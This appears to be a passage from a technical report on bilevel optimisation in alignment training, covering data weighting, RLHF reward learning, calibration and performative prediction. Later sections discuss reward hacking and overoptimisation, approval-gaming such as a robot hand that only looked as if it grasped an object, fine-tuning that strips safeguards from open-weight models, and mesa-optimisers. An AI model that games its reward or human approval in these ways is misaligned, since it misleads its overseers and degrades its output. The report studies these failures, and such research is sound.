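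They tested the method on Qwen3 models with UltraFeedback, a dataset with four ranked responses per prompt. In the online experiments, the policy generated the responses and a fixed reward model ranked them. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's response to the dataset's preferred one. The row with two responses and $\rho=0$ is ordinary SAIL.

| Responses per prompt | $\rho$ | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-8B |
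|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 7.8% | 25.0% |
| 2 | 0.02 | 10.2% | 25.0% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 7.1% | 27.7% |
| 4 | 0 | 5.9% | 23.8% |
| 4 | 0.02 | 10.5% | 24.2% |
| 4 | 0.05 | 9.4% | 28.9% |

Longer lists alone made both models slightly worse. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the reward model, which must make finer distinctions among four responses than between two. The best results combined four responses with a positive $\rho$, but two responses with the same $\rho$ scored within about a point of them, so most of the gain came from robustness rather than longer lists. The best $\rho$ differed between the models, and a poor choice could make the policy perform worse than ordinary SAIL.

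## What else in alignment training has been put in the outer problem?

Besides fitting a reward to comparisons, researchers have used the outer problem to weight training data, to combine supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, and to protect what a model learned earlier. Most of these methods replace full inner training with one or a few steps per outer update, and few of the experiments that compare them with simpler methods hold total computation equal.

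### Weights for data sources

A developer who fine-tunes a model usually has data from many sources and must decide how much of each to use. *ScaleBiO* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) learns weights for 10 or 18 sources, on models with up to 32 billion parameters. By comparison, metagradient descent chose among hundreds of thousands of individual examples, while PROBE and LeGo-BiO learned only two weights in their language-model tests.

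Each source $i$ has an outer variable $x_i$ that sets its share $p_i$ of the training data:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}},\qquad g(x,y)=\sum_i p_i\,\ell_i(y),$$

where $\ell_i$ is the average loss on source $i$. The outer objective is the loss on a validation set that resembles the intended use.

ScaleBiO is a single-loop penalty method, so it needs two copies of the model. AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, stores two running averages for each trained parameter. Fully training two copies of a 32-billion-parameter model would therefore take 512 gigabytes for the parameters, gradients and averages, at two bytes per number. ScaleBiO instead updates one randomly chosen block of parameters in each copy at a time. The parameters then take 128 gigabytes, plus memory for the gradients and averages of the active blocks, and the method runs on one server with eight 80-gigabyte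 H100 graphics cards. A method that uses second derivatives ran out of memory even on the 7-billion-parameter model.

Like other single-loop methods, ScaleBiO only approximates the inner solution. It provably brings the norm of the hypergradient below $\epsilon$ in about $\epsilon^{-7}$ iterations if the inner objective is strongly convex.

A small test with GPT-2 shows that the method can find a data mixture in addition to discarding bad data. The training data were half English and half Chinese, the validation set was 60% Chinese, and the learned weights moved close to 60% Chinese and 40% English.

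In the main tests, Pan and colleagues first learned the weights, then used them to sample 10,000 or 20,000 examples for fine-tuning. The table gives MT-Bench scores out of 10 and GSM8K accuracy. The competing methods are LESS and RHO-LOSS, which prioritises examples whose loss is much higher under the model in training than under a reference model.

| Model | MT-Bench, equal weights | MT-Bench, best rival | MT-Bench, ScaleBiO | GSM8K, equal weights | GSM8K, best rival | GSM8K, ScaleBiO |
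|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 6.11 | 6.89 | 7.12 | 53.6% | 53.8% | 56.2% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 6.66 | 7.34 | 7.76 | 65.0% | 71.6% | 74.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5.31 | 7.38 | 7.51 | 56.3% | 57.9% | 59.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | – | – | – | 78.1% | out of memory | 87.1% |

The nine-point gain on the largest model is well beyond sampling error, but equal weighting was the only baseline that ran at that size. On the smaller models, ScaleBiO leads the best rival on GSM8K by 1.5 to 2.5 points, but each score has a standard error of 1.2 to 1.4 points. Scores differ much more between set-ups. Gemma-2-9B scored 79.6% when Masiha and colleagues later ran ScaleBiO as a baseline for HG-MS, compared with 59.4% earlier.

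On a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, ScaleBiO beat the best competing method by one question out of 30 on one year's AIME, a mathematics competition, and by two on the next year's. It only tied with the best competing method when the final answer to each question was chosen by a vote over 64 of the model's answers.

All the methods could use the same extra validation examples. For MT-Bench, these were prompts that GPT-4 wrote in the style of the test. Pan and colleagues don't say that the methods had equal compute. The experiments took about 6,000 GPU-hours in total, or a month on the eight-GPU server, whereas equal weighting requires no search.

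The weights are puzzling. Nine of the 18 sources for MT-Bench were foreign-language versions of a single instruction dataset, which Pan and colleagues had included as irrelevant data. Yet Gemma's three largest weights, totalling 46%, went to the Portuguese, Korean and Italian versions. For Llama-3-8B, 71% of the weight went to a collection of real chatbot conversations, and for Qwen-2-7B, 95% went to a set of synthetic instructions. Pan and colleagues suspect that models with different pretraining need different data, and Llama-3-8B's weights did transfer to the 70-billion-parameter Llama, raising its score from 7.85 to 8.05. Repeating the search with other random seeds would show how much of the variation comes from the optimisation itself.

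### Protecting earlier training

Pan and colleagues warn that weights chosen for a single loss can lead a model to neglect safety. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when the new data are harmless. *SEAL*, by Shen, Chen, Das and Chen (2024), therefore measures safety in the outer objective. The inner problem fine-tunes the model on a user's weighted examples, and the outer problem chooses the weights so that the resulting model still does well on a separate set of safe examples. SEAL then fine-tunes on the highest-ranked data. Compared with random selection, it increased win rates by 8.5% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 9.7% on Merlinite-7B. It uses a penalty method, so it too approximates the inner solution, and choosing the data takes computation that random selection doesn't need.

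*One Algorithm, Two Goals* (Chen, Yang and Wu, 2026) presents DualSFT, which protects general abilities instead of safety and selects parameters as well as data. One outer problem picks the 10% of examples to train on, and another picks the 5% of parameters to update. Both use the same objective, which adds the validation loss on the new task to a measure of how far the model's predictions have drifted from the original model's.

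Solving either problem exactly would mean fine-tuning once for every possible selection. DualSFT instead trains briefly on 5% of the data and imagines a single further gradient step. Let $v$ be the gradient of the outer objective and $g_n$ the training gradient of example $n$. To first order, a step of size $\eta$ on example $n$ lowers the outer objective through parameter $d$ by

$$M_{n,d}=\eta\,v_d\,g_{n,d}.$$

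Each row of this matrix sums to an example's score, and each column sums to a parameter's score. Take $\eta=1$, $v=(1,1)$, $g_1=(2,0)$ and $g_2=(1,-1)$. The examples score 2 and 0 and the parameters score 3 and −1, so we would keep the first example and the first parameter. However, we make each selection independently of the other, and freezing the second parameter would raise the second example's score from 0 to 1. Under DualSFT's own approximation, ignoring this interaction loses about 5% of the achievable improvement for data and 4% for parameters. The full method also corrects for curvature.

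The table gives results for Llama-3.2-3B after training on code, averaged over three seeds. The last column averages four tests unrelated to code.

| Training | Code | Unrelated tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.7% | 50.9% |
| All data, all parameters | 44.7% | 45.2% |
| Random 10% of data, all parameters | 38.6% | 50.4% |
| Best combination of separate selection methods | 39.4% | 49.9% |
| DualSFT | 43.7% | 50.5% |

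DualSFT learned almost as much about code as full fine-tuning and forgot almost nothing. But using a random tenth of the data preserved the unrelated abilities just as well, so the clear benefit of careful selection is the better code score. The drift term still matters, because without it the score on unrelated tasks fell to 47.3%. Gemma-3-4B and Qwen-3.5-9B gave similar results. The combined methods had the same data and parameter budgets as DualSFT, but the comparison doesn't control for the computation used in selection. None of the four unrelated tests measures safety.

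### Supervised training around reinforcement learning

Reasoning models usually learn from worked solutions first and then from reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. DeepSeek-R1, for example, went through several rounds of both. In Chen, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Two-Stage Training*, the second stage becomes the inner problem of the first. Their method, BRIDGE, splits the model into its original parameters $y$ and an *adapter* $x$, a small set of added parameters:

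$$\max_x\;J_{\text{SFT}}(x,y^*(x))\quad\text{subject to}\quad y^*(x)=\arg\max_y\;J_{\text{RL}}(x,y).$$

Here $J_{\text{SFT}}$ is the log-likelihood of the worked solutions, and $J_{\text{RL}}$ is the reward for correct answers minus a KL penalty. The goal is to find an adapter with which reinforcement learning produces a model that also fits the worked solutions.

BRIDGE uses a penalty method. The main parameters follow a mixture of both gradients, while a second copy $z$ follows the reinforcement learning gradient alone, with one step per iteration. The adapter then follows

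$$(1-\lambda)\nabla_xJ_{\text{SFT}}(x,y)+\lambda\big[\nabla_xJ_{\text{RL}}(x,y)-\nabla_xJ_{\text{RL}}(x,z)\big].$$

Chen and colleagues call the difference $J_{\text{RL}}(x,y)-J_{\text{RL}}(x,z)$ the cooperative gain, and argue that maximising it ensures that joint training beats reinforcement learning alone. The formulation doesn't guarantee this, because if $z$ were the exact inner solution, it would have the highest possible $J_{\text{RL}}$ for that adapter, and the difference could never be positive.

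The experiments also enforce the inner problem weakly, so BRIDGE as tested is a compromise between imitation and reward. With $\lambda$ set to 0.5, the gap has the same weight as the outer objective. This is a weight of 1 in the notation of the penalty section, and in that section's small example it gives a hypergradient of −0.22 instead of −0.5.

The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests and training time in hours. The alternating baseline takes one supervised step after each reinforcement learning step, without linking the two.

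| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Hours | Qwen3-8B-Base | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 32.2% | 6.1 | 42.9% | 38.5 |
| Two stages | 32.2% | 12.3 | 45.5% | 39.1 |
| Alternating | 33.4% | – | 46.9% | – |
| BRIDGE | 36.0% | 6.9 | 49.9% | 33.5 |

BRIDGE was faster than two-stage training because the first stage taught the model to write very long answers, which slowed down the second. But BRIDGE used more memory per card, 59 gigabytes instead of 46 for the smaller model and 67 instead of 61 for the larger.

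The accuracy gains depend heavily on two very short tests, AMC 2023 and AIME. The average counts each test equally, and AMC 2023 has only 40 questions. On the 8-billion-parameter model, BRIDGE answered seven more of them than two-stage training did, which accounts for 3.5 points of its 4.4-point lead in average accuracy. On the smaller model, two extra questions on AMC and two on AIME account for nearly all of the lead over the alternating baseline. That baseline is the best comparison for judging the bilevel terms, but the published resource figures don't show whether it used the same amount of computation as BRIDGE.

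### Rewards from other kinds of data

Three other papers also learn the reward in the outer problem, but from different data. *From Data to Rewards* (Benechehab, Singer and colleagues, 2025) uses only demonstrations. *Joint Demonstration and Preference Learning Improves Policy Alignment with Human Feedback* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) uses both demonstrations and comparisons. *Generalizing Reward Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Preference Learning* (Jia, 2024) uses comparisons from several domains to learn a reward for new ones.

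| Data for the reward | Outer objective | Inner objective | Inner problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Likelihood of the demonstrations under the trained model | Reward plus an entropy bonus | Solved by formula in a simple case, otherwise by training and implicit differentiation |
| Demonstrations and comparisons | Likelihood of the demonstrations under the policy, plus likelihood of the comparisons under the reward | Reward minus a KL penalty | One or a few rounds of policy training per reward update |
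| Comparisons from several domains | Likelihood of the comparisons under each domain's policy | Fine-tuning on each domain's answers, weighted by reward | A fixed number of steps, with unrolling |

A one-dimensional case shows what a reward learned from demonstrations contains. Suppose the demonstrated answers scatter around the right value with variance $\sigma^2$. The reward is $-u$ times the squared distance between the model's answer and a demonstrated one, and the entropy bonus has weight $\beta$. For a model whose answers are normally distributed with variance $b$, the part of the inner objective that depends on $b$ is $-ub+\tfrac\beta2\log b$, so training gives $b=\beta/(2u)$. The demonstrations are most likely when $b=\sigma^2$, and the best reward therefore has

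$$u=\frac{\beta}{2\sigma^2}.$$

When demonstrations are noisier, the reward should penalise departures from them less. With $\beta=1$ and $\sigma^2=4$, the best $u$ is 0.125. A fixed $u$ of 1 would give the model a variance of 0.5, which is far too low.

The benefit over ordinary training is doubtful, because we can maximise the likelihood of demonstrations directly without a reward. Benechehab and colleagues compared the two on predicting the movement of a simulated robot. On one dataset, the learned reward reduced the squared error from 4.25 with direct training to 1.90, but it raised the negative log-likelihood, which is the outer objective, from 0.47 to 2.08. The fixed reward with $u=1$ already reduced the squared error to 1.99, so learning the reward mainly improved the negative log-likelihood, from 5.28 to 2.08. Every model trained for 400 epochs, not counting the search for the reward.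 They have not yet tested the method on language models.

In joint learning, the demonstrations are what link the two levels. Without them, the problem is just a single round of RLHF. The gradient of the demonstration term needs no Hessian, because the KL-penalised inner problem has a known solution. Taking the logarithm of that solution and differentiating gives

$$\nabla_x\log\pi_x(a\mid s)=\frac1\beta\Big(\nabla_xr_x(s,a)-\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi_x}\big[\nabla_xr_x(s,a')\big]\Big).$$

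An update raises the reward of demonstrated responses and lowers the reward of the policy's own responses. In practice, the policy that generates those responses isn't yet optimal for the current reward.

Li and colleagues explain the advantage of joint learning with an example of two equally good responses. Suppose 100 demonstrations are split evenly between them, and 10 comparisons happen to favour the first by six to four. Standard RLHF starts from the even split and then applies the reward learned from the comparisons, so with a KL weight of 1 it gives the first response 60% of the time. Joint learning pools the demonstrations and comparisons, and gives the first response $56/110$ of the time, or about 51%. A larger KL weight would also reduce RLHF's error here, but not in the reverse case, where 10 uneven demonstrations set the starting point and 100 comparisons are evenly split. Pooling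 assumes that people's demonstrations and comparisons reflect the same reward.

On three simulated robots, joint learning clearly beat RLHF for the same number of policy training steps. The test favoured joint learning because the demonstrations came from an expert, the comparisons covered only poor and middling behaviour, and RLHF's reward model was trained without the expert data. Li and colleagues also report better results than RLHF on language models with 160 million and 1 billion parameters. The same reward model was used to select the demonstrations and score these results, which favours a method that makes more use of the demonstrations.

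Jia's inner problem weights each answer in a domain's fine-tuning data by $e^{r_x(s,a)/\beta}$, so with $\beta=1$ an answer whose reward is one point higher counts 2.7 times as much. The outer loop adjusts the reward until fine-tuning with these weights produces policies that agree with people's comparisons in every training domain. The learned reward can then be used to weight answers in a new domain without any new comparisons, though the domain still has to supply example answers because the method reweights existing text. Jia reports better results than a range of baselines on 22 held-out domains: four for generating text with a given sentiment and 18 for answering questions.

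### Correcting overconfidence

The experiments on CALM, the BOME-style calibration method from Jin and colleagues, are unusual because they isolate the effect of the bilevel formulation. One ablation makes the problem single-level by adding the outer objective to the training loss with a tuned weight. Another alternates between the two objectives without the term that links them.

The table gives results on multiple-choice questions after fine-tuning on general instructions. *Calibration error* is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. *Temperature scaling* divides all of a trained model's scores by one number to make the model less confident.

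| Model | Error, untreated | Error, temperature scaling | Error, single-level | Error, CALM | Accuracy, untreated | Accuracy, CALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.143 | 0.105 | 66.80% | 64.45% |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.048 | 0.038 | 44.70% | 44.95% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.139 | 0.088 | 59.70% | 58.95% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.210 | 0.082 | 59.80% | 51.60% |

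CALM had a lower calibration error than the single-level version on all four models, which is some of the most direct evidence that a bilevel term helps in language-model training. The alternating version did worse on three models. On the fourth, Mistral, its calibration error was low but its accuracy fell to 25.8%, about what guessing would give. CALM also lost eight points of accuracy on Mistral. Jin and colleagues allowed a drop of that size because they selected settings by calibration error, provided accuracy stayed above 80% of the original. Results on Mistral and Llama also varied noticeably between random seeds.

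CALM's closest rival, a fine-tuning method designed for calibration, had a comparable tuning budget. When models were trained on one set of open-ended questions and tested on another, the rival's average error was 0.111, compared with 0.067 for CALM and 0.085 for the untreated models. If data from the target domain are available, temperature scaling is the better choice, because it needs no training and had a lower error than CALM on all four models in that setting.

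It's unclear whether solving CALM's inner problem exactly would improve the method. A sufficiently flexible network could learn to cancel any rescaling or shift of its scores. Its adjusted predictions would then be the same for all values of the outer variables, so the outer objective would be constant and its hypergradient zero. CALM takes only a few inner steps and trains a limited set of added parameters, and its effect may depend on both of these limits.

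### Safeguards against later fine-tuning

Once a developer releases a model's parameters, other people can fine-tune it and may remove its safety training, deliberately or by accident. To prevent this, the developer can put the released parameters $x$ in the outer problem:

$$\min_x\;L(x)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[U(y_T(x))\big].$$

Here $L$ is the loss on ordinary tasks, $y_T(x)$ is the model after someone else has fine-tuned it for $T$ steps, $U$ measures how unsafe that model is, and $\gamma$ sets the balance between $L$ and $U$. The average is over simulated fine-tuning runs. The problem has the same structure as MAML, except that the starting point should make certain things hard to learn instead of easy.

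*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) trains models this way, with a limited number of simulated steps and first-order gradients, and reports safeguards that survive hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and another again in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They found that the safeguards were much less durable than the original tests had suggested, and that small changes to the evaluation, even a different random seed, could alter the result.

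In the other uses in this section, the developer also runs the inner training. A rough approximation reduces performance somewhat, but the developer can check the result by training the final model. Here somebody else runs the inner training and can choose the data, the optimiser and the number of steps. A safeguard trained against short simulated runs has been optimised only for those runs. The MAML example gives a reason to expect it to work less well against longer runs, because each step there halved the influence of the starting point, which is all the developer controls.

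## Can the outer objective reward the wrong thing?

Yes, and the usual outer objective for bilevel RLHF does. It measures the reward model's error in predicting people's choices between responses from the current policy. A more accurate reward model lowers this error, but so does a reward that makes the policy produce responses that are easier to compare, even if the policy's responses get worse.

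### Stable and optimal points

*Performative prediction* is the study of predictions that influence what they predict. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Let $D(x)$ be the distribution of data that appears once a model with parameters $x$ is in use, and let $\ell_x(c)$ be its loss on a data point $c$. There are two ways to define a solution:

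$$x_S\in\arg\min_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{c\sim D(x_S)}\big[\ell_x(c)\big],\qquad x_O\in\arg\min_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{c\sim D(x)}\big[\ell_x(c)\big].$$

The model $x_S$ is *performatively stable*, meaning that if we collect data while it is in use and refit, we get the same model back. The model $x_O$ is *performatively optimal*, meaning that it has the lowest loss of any model when each is judged on the data it brings about. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, stress that neither property implies the other. They also note that stability is easier to check, because it requires data from only one model, whereas checking optimality requires data from every model.

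A biased-coin example in Perdomo and colleagues' paper shows the difference. In one version, the model predicts an event with probability $0.5+x$, and the event then happens with probability $0.7+0.2x$. If we start at $x=0$ and keep refitting, the prediction goes from 0.5 to 0.70, 0.74 and 0.748, and settles at 0.75, which matches the event's actual probability. The optimal model predicts 0.833, although the event then happens only 76.7% of the time. Its expected squared error is still lower than the refitted model's (0.183 versus 0.188), because its exaggerated prediction makes the event more certain.

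In RLHF, $x$ is the reward model and $D(x)$ is the distribution of comparisons from a policy trained on that model, as *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) explains. Repeated RLHF refits the reward model to the latest comparisons, so if it converges, it reaches a stable point. The solution to PARL's bilevel problem is instead the optimal point. A stable point corresponds to a Cournot equilibrium, and the optimal point to a Stackelberg equilibrium.

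Repeated RLHF may not converge. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated refitting converges if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the data don't change too much when the model changes. Wolf and colleagues point out that RLHF generally violates the last condition, because a small change in the reward can greatly change the optimal policy. Their experiments used a KL weight of 0.0001. At that weight, if two responses start out equally likely, a reward gap of 0.001 makes the optimal policy choose the higher-reward one about 22,000 times as often as the other.

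The experiments ran four rounds of RLHF on a 410-million-parameter policy, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model standing in for human judges. The learned reward came closer to the judge's with each round, but the gains levelled off after three rounds. Some overoptimisation also remained, with the policy still exploiting errors in the learned reward. The best set-up pooled the comparisons from all rounds and restarted the policy from the same model each time. Policies that continued from an overoptimised predecessor often failed to recover. Restarting also fits the theory better, because $D(x)$ assumes that the data depend only on the current reward.

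### A policy with too many bad responses

The next calculation is original to this report and extends the two-response example from the section on human preferences. Every response is either good or bad, the reference policy produces each kind half the time, and the KL weight is 1. People prefer a good response to a bad one 95% of the time, and choose at random between two responses of equal quality.

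Let $x$ be the reward of a good response minus that of a bad one. As before, $p=1/(1+e^{-x})$ is both the optimal policy's share of good responses and the predicted preference for good over bad. On a pair of unequal quality, the expected loss is

$$\ell(x)=-0.95\log p-0.05\log(1-p).$$

Pairs of unequal quality make up a share $2p(1-p)$ of the total, and the loss on the rest is $\log2$, so the outer objective is

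$$\phi(x)=\log2-2p(1-p)\big[\log2-\ell(x)\big].$$

Ordinary fitting minimises $\ell$ and recovers the correct gap, $\log(0.95/0.05)\approx2.94$. This is a stable point, because any policy that gives both kinds of response leads to the same fit. Minimising $\phi$ gives a gap of only 1.16:

| | Ordinary fit | Bilevel optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Reward gap | 2.94 | 1.16 |
| Bad responses | 5.0% | 23.9% |
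| Predicted preference for good over bad | 95.0% | 76.1% |
| Pairs of unequal quality | 9.5% | 36.4% |
| Loss on unequal pairs | 0.199 | 0.331 |
| Average loss | 0.646 | 0.561 |

As in the earlier example, the bilevel solution has a lower average loss despite a less accurate reward model, because fewer of its pairs are coin flips. But here it also produces nearly five times as many bad responses.

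Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, divide a change in this kind of loss into *learning*, which is better prediction on the current data, and *steering*, which moves the data somewhere more favourable. If we start from the ordinary fit and reduce the gap to 1.16 without changing the data, the average loss rises from 0.646 to 0.659, so learning has got worse. Letting the policy adapt then lowers the loss to 0.561, which means the whole improvement comes from steering.

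A weaker KL penalty increases the contrast. With a weight of 0.1, the policy from the ordinary fit almost never gives a bad response, while the bilevel optimum shrinks the gap to 0.15 and gives bad responses 18% of the time. Changing the loss to squared error doesn't help much either. With a KL weight of 1, the bilevel solution then gives bad responses about 26% of the time.

The ordinary fit does so well here partly because the reward model can represent people's preferences exactly. When it can't, the best fit depends on which policy generated the comparisons, as *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out. A stable reward may then be a poor one. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) likewise warn in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that stable models can be far from optimal.

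A bad policy can also go undetected because it is stable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data they produce don't contradict the model. Suppose the reward gap were −8, so that 99.97% of responses were bad. In a sample of 1,000 pairs, there would be about an even chance that no pair contained both a good and a bad response. In that case, there would be no reason to change the reward when refitting it.

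### The same incentive in published work

*Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) describes this incentive in a setting without a reward model, where a video platform predicts how much people will watch. The platform can improve its predictions by studying its users, or by steering them towards more predictable behaviour, for example by rewarding creators whose videos are all alike. The paper proves that the benefit of steering is limited by how much the platform can change people's behaviour. This limit offers little protection in RLHF, where the reward exists to change the policy's behaviour.

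Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, study forecasters who influence what they forecast. A *proper scoring rule* gives the best expected score to an honest forecast, as long as the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. The logarithmic loss used to fit reward models, with its sign reversed, is one example. Oesterheld and colleagues show that when forecasts affect outcomes, the forecast with the best expected score is generally not honest. In their simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10 percentage points were common.

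One of their examples is a newspaper's forecast of a bank run, which readers use to decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate if published. Under the logarithmic rule, 10% and 90% have equally good expected scores and 60% has a worse one, because its outcome is less certain. A forecaster restricted to honest forecasts would therefore still have a reason to avoid 60%, but no reason to choose 10%, which probably saves the bank, over 90%, which probably ruins it. Similarly, a reward model can have a low prediction loss whether the predictable behaviour is good or bad.

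Changing the scoring rule only partly solves the problem. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) proves that, in its model, no strictly proper rule makes an honest forecast optimal unless the probability is exactly one half or at one of the extremes. Fining forecasters caught misreporting doesn't change this. Oesterheld and colleagues find that for two outcomes, if the forecaster's influence is limited, a suitable rule can bring the best-scoring forecast as close to honesty as we like. With more than two outcomes, this is impossible in general. They also show that stable forecasts are always honest, which is an argument for refitting instead of optimising through the effect on the data.

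### Do exploration, other utilities or regularisers help?

Ding and colleagues defend the extra term in SAIL's gradient as a way to explore diverse responses. The toy case partly supports this, since pairs of unequal quality become almost four times as common. But exploration is useful when it improves later decisions, and in the toy case 24% of responses at the bilevel optimum are bad even with unlimited data, when there is nothing left to learn.

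SAIL's term also favours the wrong comparisons for exploration, because it makes examples about which the reward model is uncertain rarer. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) lists picking such examples as one of several helpful ways to choose what people compare.

Giving the term less weight limits the damage. Ding and colleagues got their best results when they multiplied the added gradients by 0.2 or 0.3. Multiplying the data term by 0.2 in the toy case cuts the share of bad responses from 24% to 12%, still more than twice the 5% from ordinary fitting. The ordinary DPO data in SAIL's training mix should weaken the effect further, but SAIL's experiments don't isolate the term, so they don't show whether it is harmful in practice.

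PARL's general form leaves more room for a solution, because the designer can maximise any evaluation of the policy's behaviour plus a *regulariser*, a term that depends only on the reward parameters. Chakraborty and colleagues present the prediction loss, their outer objective for RLHF, as a special case of this form.

A different evaluation can remove the incentive to produce bad responses. Suppose people compare each of the policy's responses with one from the reference policy, and the outer objective is how often the policy wins. In the toy case, the policy's win rate is $0.275+0.45p$, which is 70% for the ordinary fit and 62% for the bilevel solution above. Every extra good response improves the outer objective, so the best gap is unlimited, and the designer would need another term to keep the policy near the reference.

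However, this replaces predictability with human approval, which is not the same as quality. Casper and colleagues argue that people can be misled, so a model can gain approval by doing things that look good but aren't. They cite a robot hand, trained on people's judgements of flat images, that learned to place itself between the viewer and an object so that it appeared to be grasping it. They also cite a study in which evaluators missed over half of the critical errors in a model's summaries, even with unlimited time. If the outer objective is approval, solving the bilevel problem more accurately gives us a reward that is better at producing approved behaviour, whether or not that behaviour is good.

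Regularisers are less promising. The most common kind penalises large rewards, which would push the gap in the toy case even further below 1.16. A penalty of $0.05(x-3.37)^2$ would restore the correct gap of 2.94, but we could choose its centre and weight only if we already knew the 95% figure that the comparisons were meant to measure.

We could also discard pairs of equal quality. The toy case then gives the correct gap again, because all the remaining pairs are equally predictable. With three or more levels of quality, however, the incentive would return, because the policy would still influence which unequal pairs occur, and pairs that differ greatly in quality are easier to predict than close ones.

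Another possible repair is to subtract the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. The outer objective for the toy case becomes

$$2p(1-p)\big[\ell(x)-0.199\big],$$

which is zero at the correct gap. But it also approaches zero when the policy almost always gives one kind of response, because there are then hardly any unequal pairs to mispredict. At a gap of −8, where nearly every response is bad, the corrected loss is 0.005. At a gap of 1.16, with 24% bad responses, it is 0.048. A much worse reward therefore scores about ten times better, and an optimiser that starts in the wrong place could move towards it.

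### When an outer loop changes the data

These examples assume that the outer optimiser knows how the data respond. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested whether an outer loop can find such an effect by trial and error. The paper uses *auto-induced distributional shift* to mean a change in a learner's data caused by the learner's own behaviour. An incentive to cause such a shift is *hidden* if it exists but the learning algorithm doesn't act on it.

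The outer loop was *population-based training*, which trains many learners in parallel. After each interval, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth, then randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. The performance measure was the same with and without the outer loop.

They designed two simple environments as *unit tests*, in which a learner should ignore an opportunity to change its future data. In the first, the learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if its second prediction is above 0.5, the first number becomes perfectly predictable at the next step. The learner would have to accept an extra squared error of about 0.25 now to make its task easier later.

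The second unit test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous action:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Krueger and colleagues gave an agent the objective of maximising only its immediate reward. Defecting always earns 0.5 more than cooperating at the current step, so the agent should defect, even though an agent that always defects earns −0.5 per step and one that always cooperates earns 0.

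Learners without an outer loop almost always passed both tests. They often failed with population-based training, especially in large populations with short intervals. In the prisoner's dilemma, the learners that happened to cooperate had better scores at the end of an interval, so the outer loop copied them. In a control experiment, a different outer optimiser that summed rewards over several steps also produced cooperation.

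Cooperation can also arise without an outer loop. In three of five runs, Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, cooperated 80–90% of the time. The agent usually repeated its previous action, so it mostly saw cooperation rewarded after it had cooperated and defection punished after it had defected. This led it to overestimate the value of cooperating.

Their proposed remedy, *context swapping*, moves the learners between separate copies of the environment, so that the benefit of one learner's action goes to the next learner to arrive in that copy. A learner that sacrifices its current score to improve its future data therefore helps a competitor, and the outer loop no longer favours it. Swapping brought behaviour in both unit tests close to that of learners without an outer loop. It worked less well with small populations and short intervals. With ten learners and an interval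 of one step, up to 20% of actions were still cooperative.

The third environment simulated news recommendation. At each step, a small neural network predicted which type of article a user would click and showed that type at the top. Seeing an article increased the user's interest in its topic. Users who liked what they saw became more likely to return, and others became less likely to. The network could therefore become more accurate either by learning about its users or by ending up with users who were easier to predict.

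Population-based training made the recommender more accurate and faster to train, averaged over 20 runs. It also changed the mix of users faster, and changed users' interests faster and by more. After a few hundred steps, typically only one type of user remained. Population-based training caused more shift than ordinary training only in recommenders with more than 60% accuracy. At lower accuracy it caused less, so an early test with a weak model could miss the problem. Context swapping had worked in the unit tests but was not effective here.

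These experiments are only indirect evidence about bilevel RLHF. The recommendation environment is built to produce the shift, and the experiments measure how much an outer loop adds to it. Population-based training also copies the learners' parameters along with their settings, which gives it more control than an outer problem that can only choose $x$. But it could find the benefit of changing the data only by chance, whereas PARL computes that benefit in its data term and optimises for it.

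### Inner and outer problems are not inner and outer alignment

AI safety researchers also use "inner" and "outer" for two kinds of alignment. *Outer alignment* is about whether the training objective matches what the designer wants. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) distinguishes it from *inner alignment*, which concerns what a trained model itself aims for. Training may produce a *mesa-optimiser*, a model that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective. The inner alignment problem is that this objective may differ from the training objective.

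The inner and outer problems of bilevel optimisation are calculations, and solving them exactly does not settle either question. The toy case is a failure of outer alignment. Its bilevel problem has an exact solution, but the outer objective $f$ is *misspecified* because it measures predictability instead of quality. Optimising $f$ more accurately can then make the policy worse, and the hypergradient does not show this because it only describes how to improve $f$.

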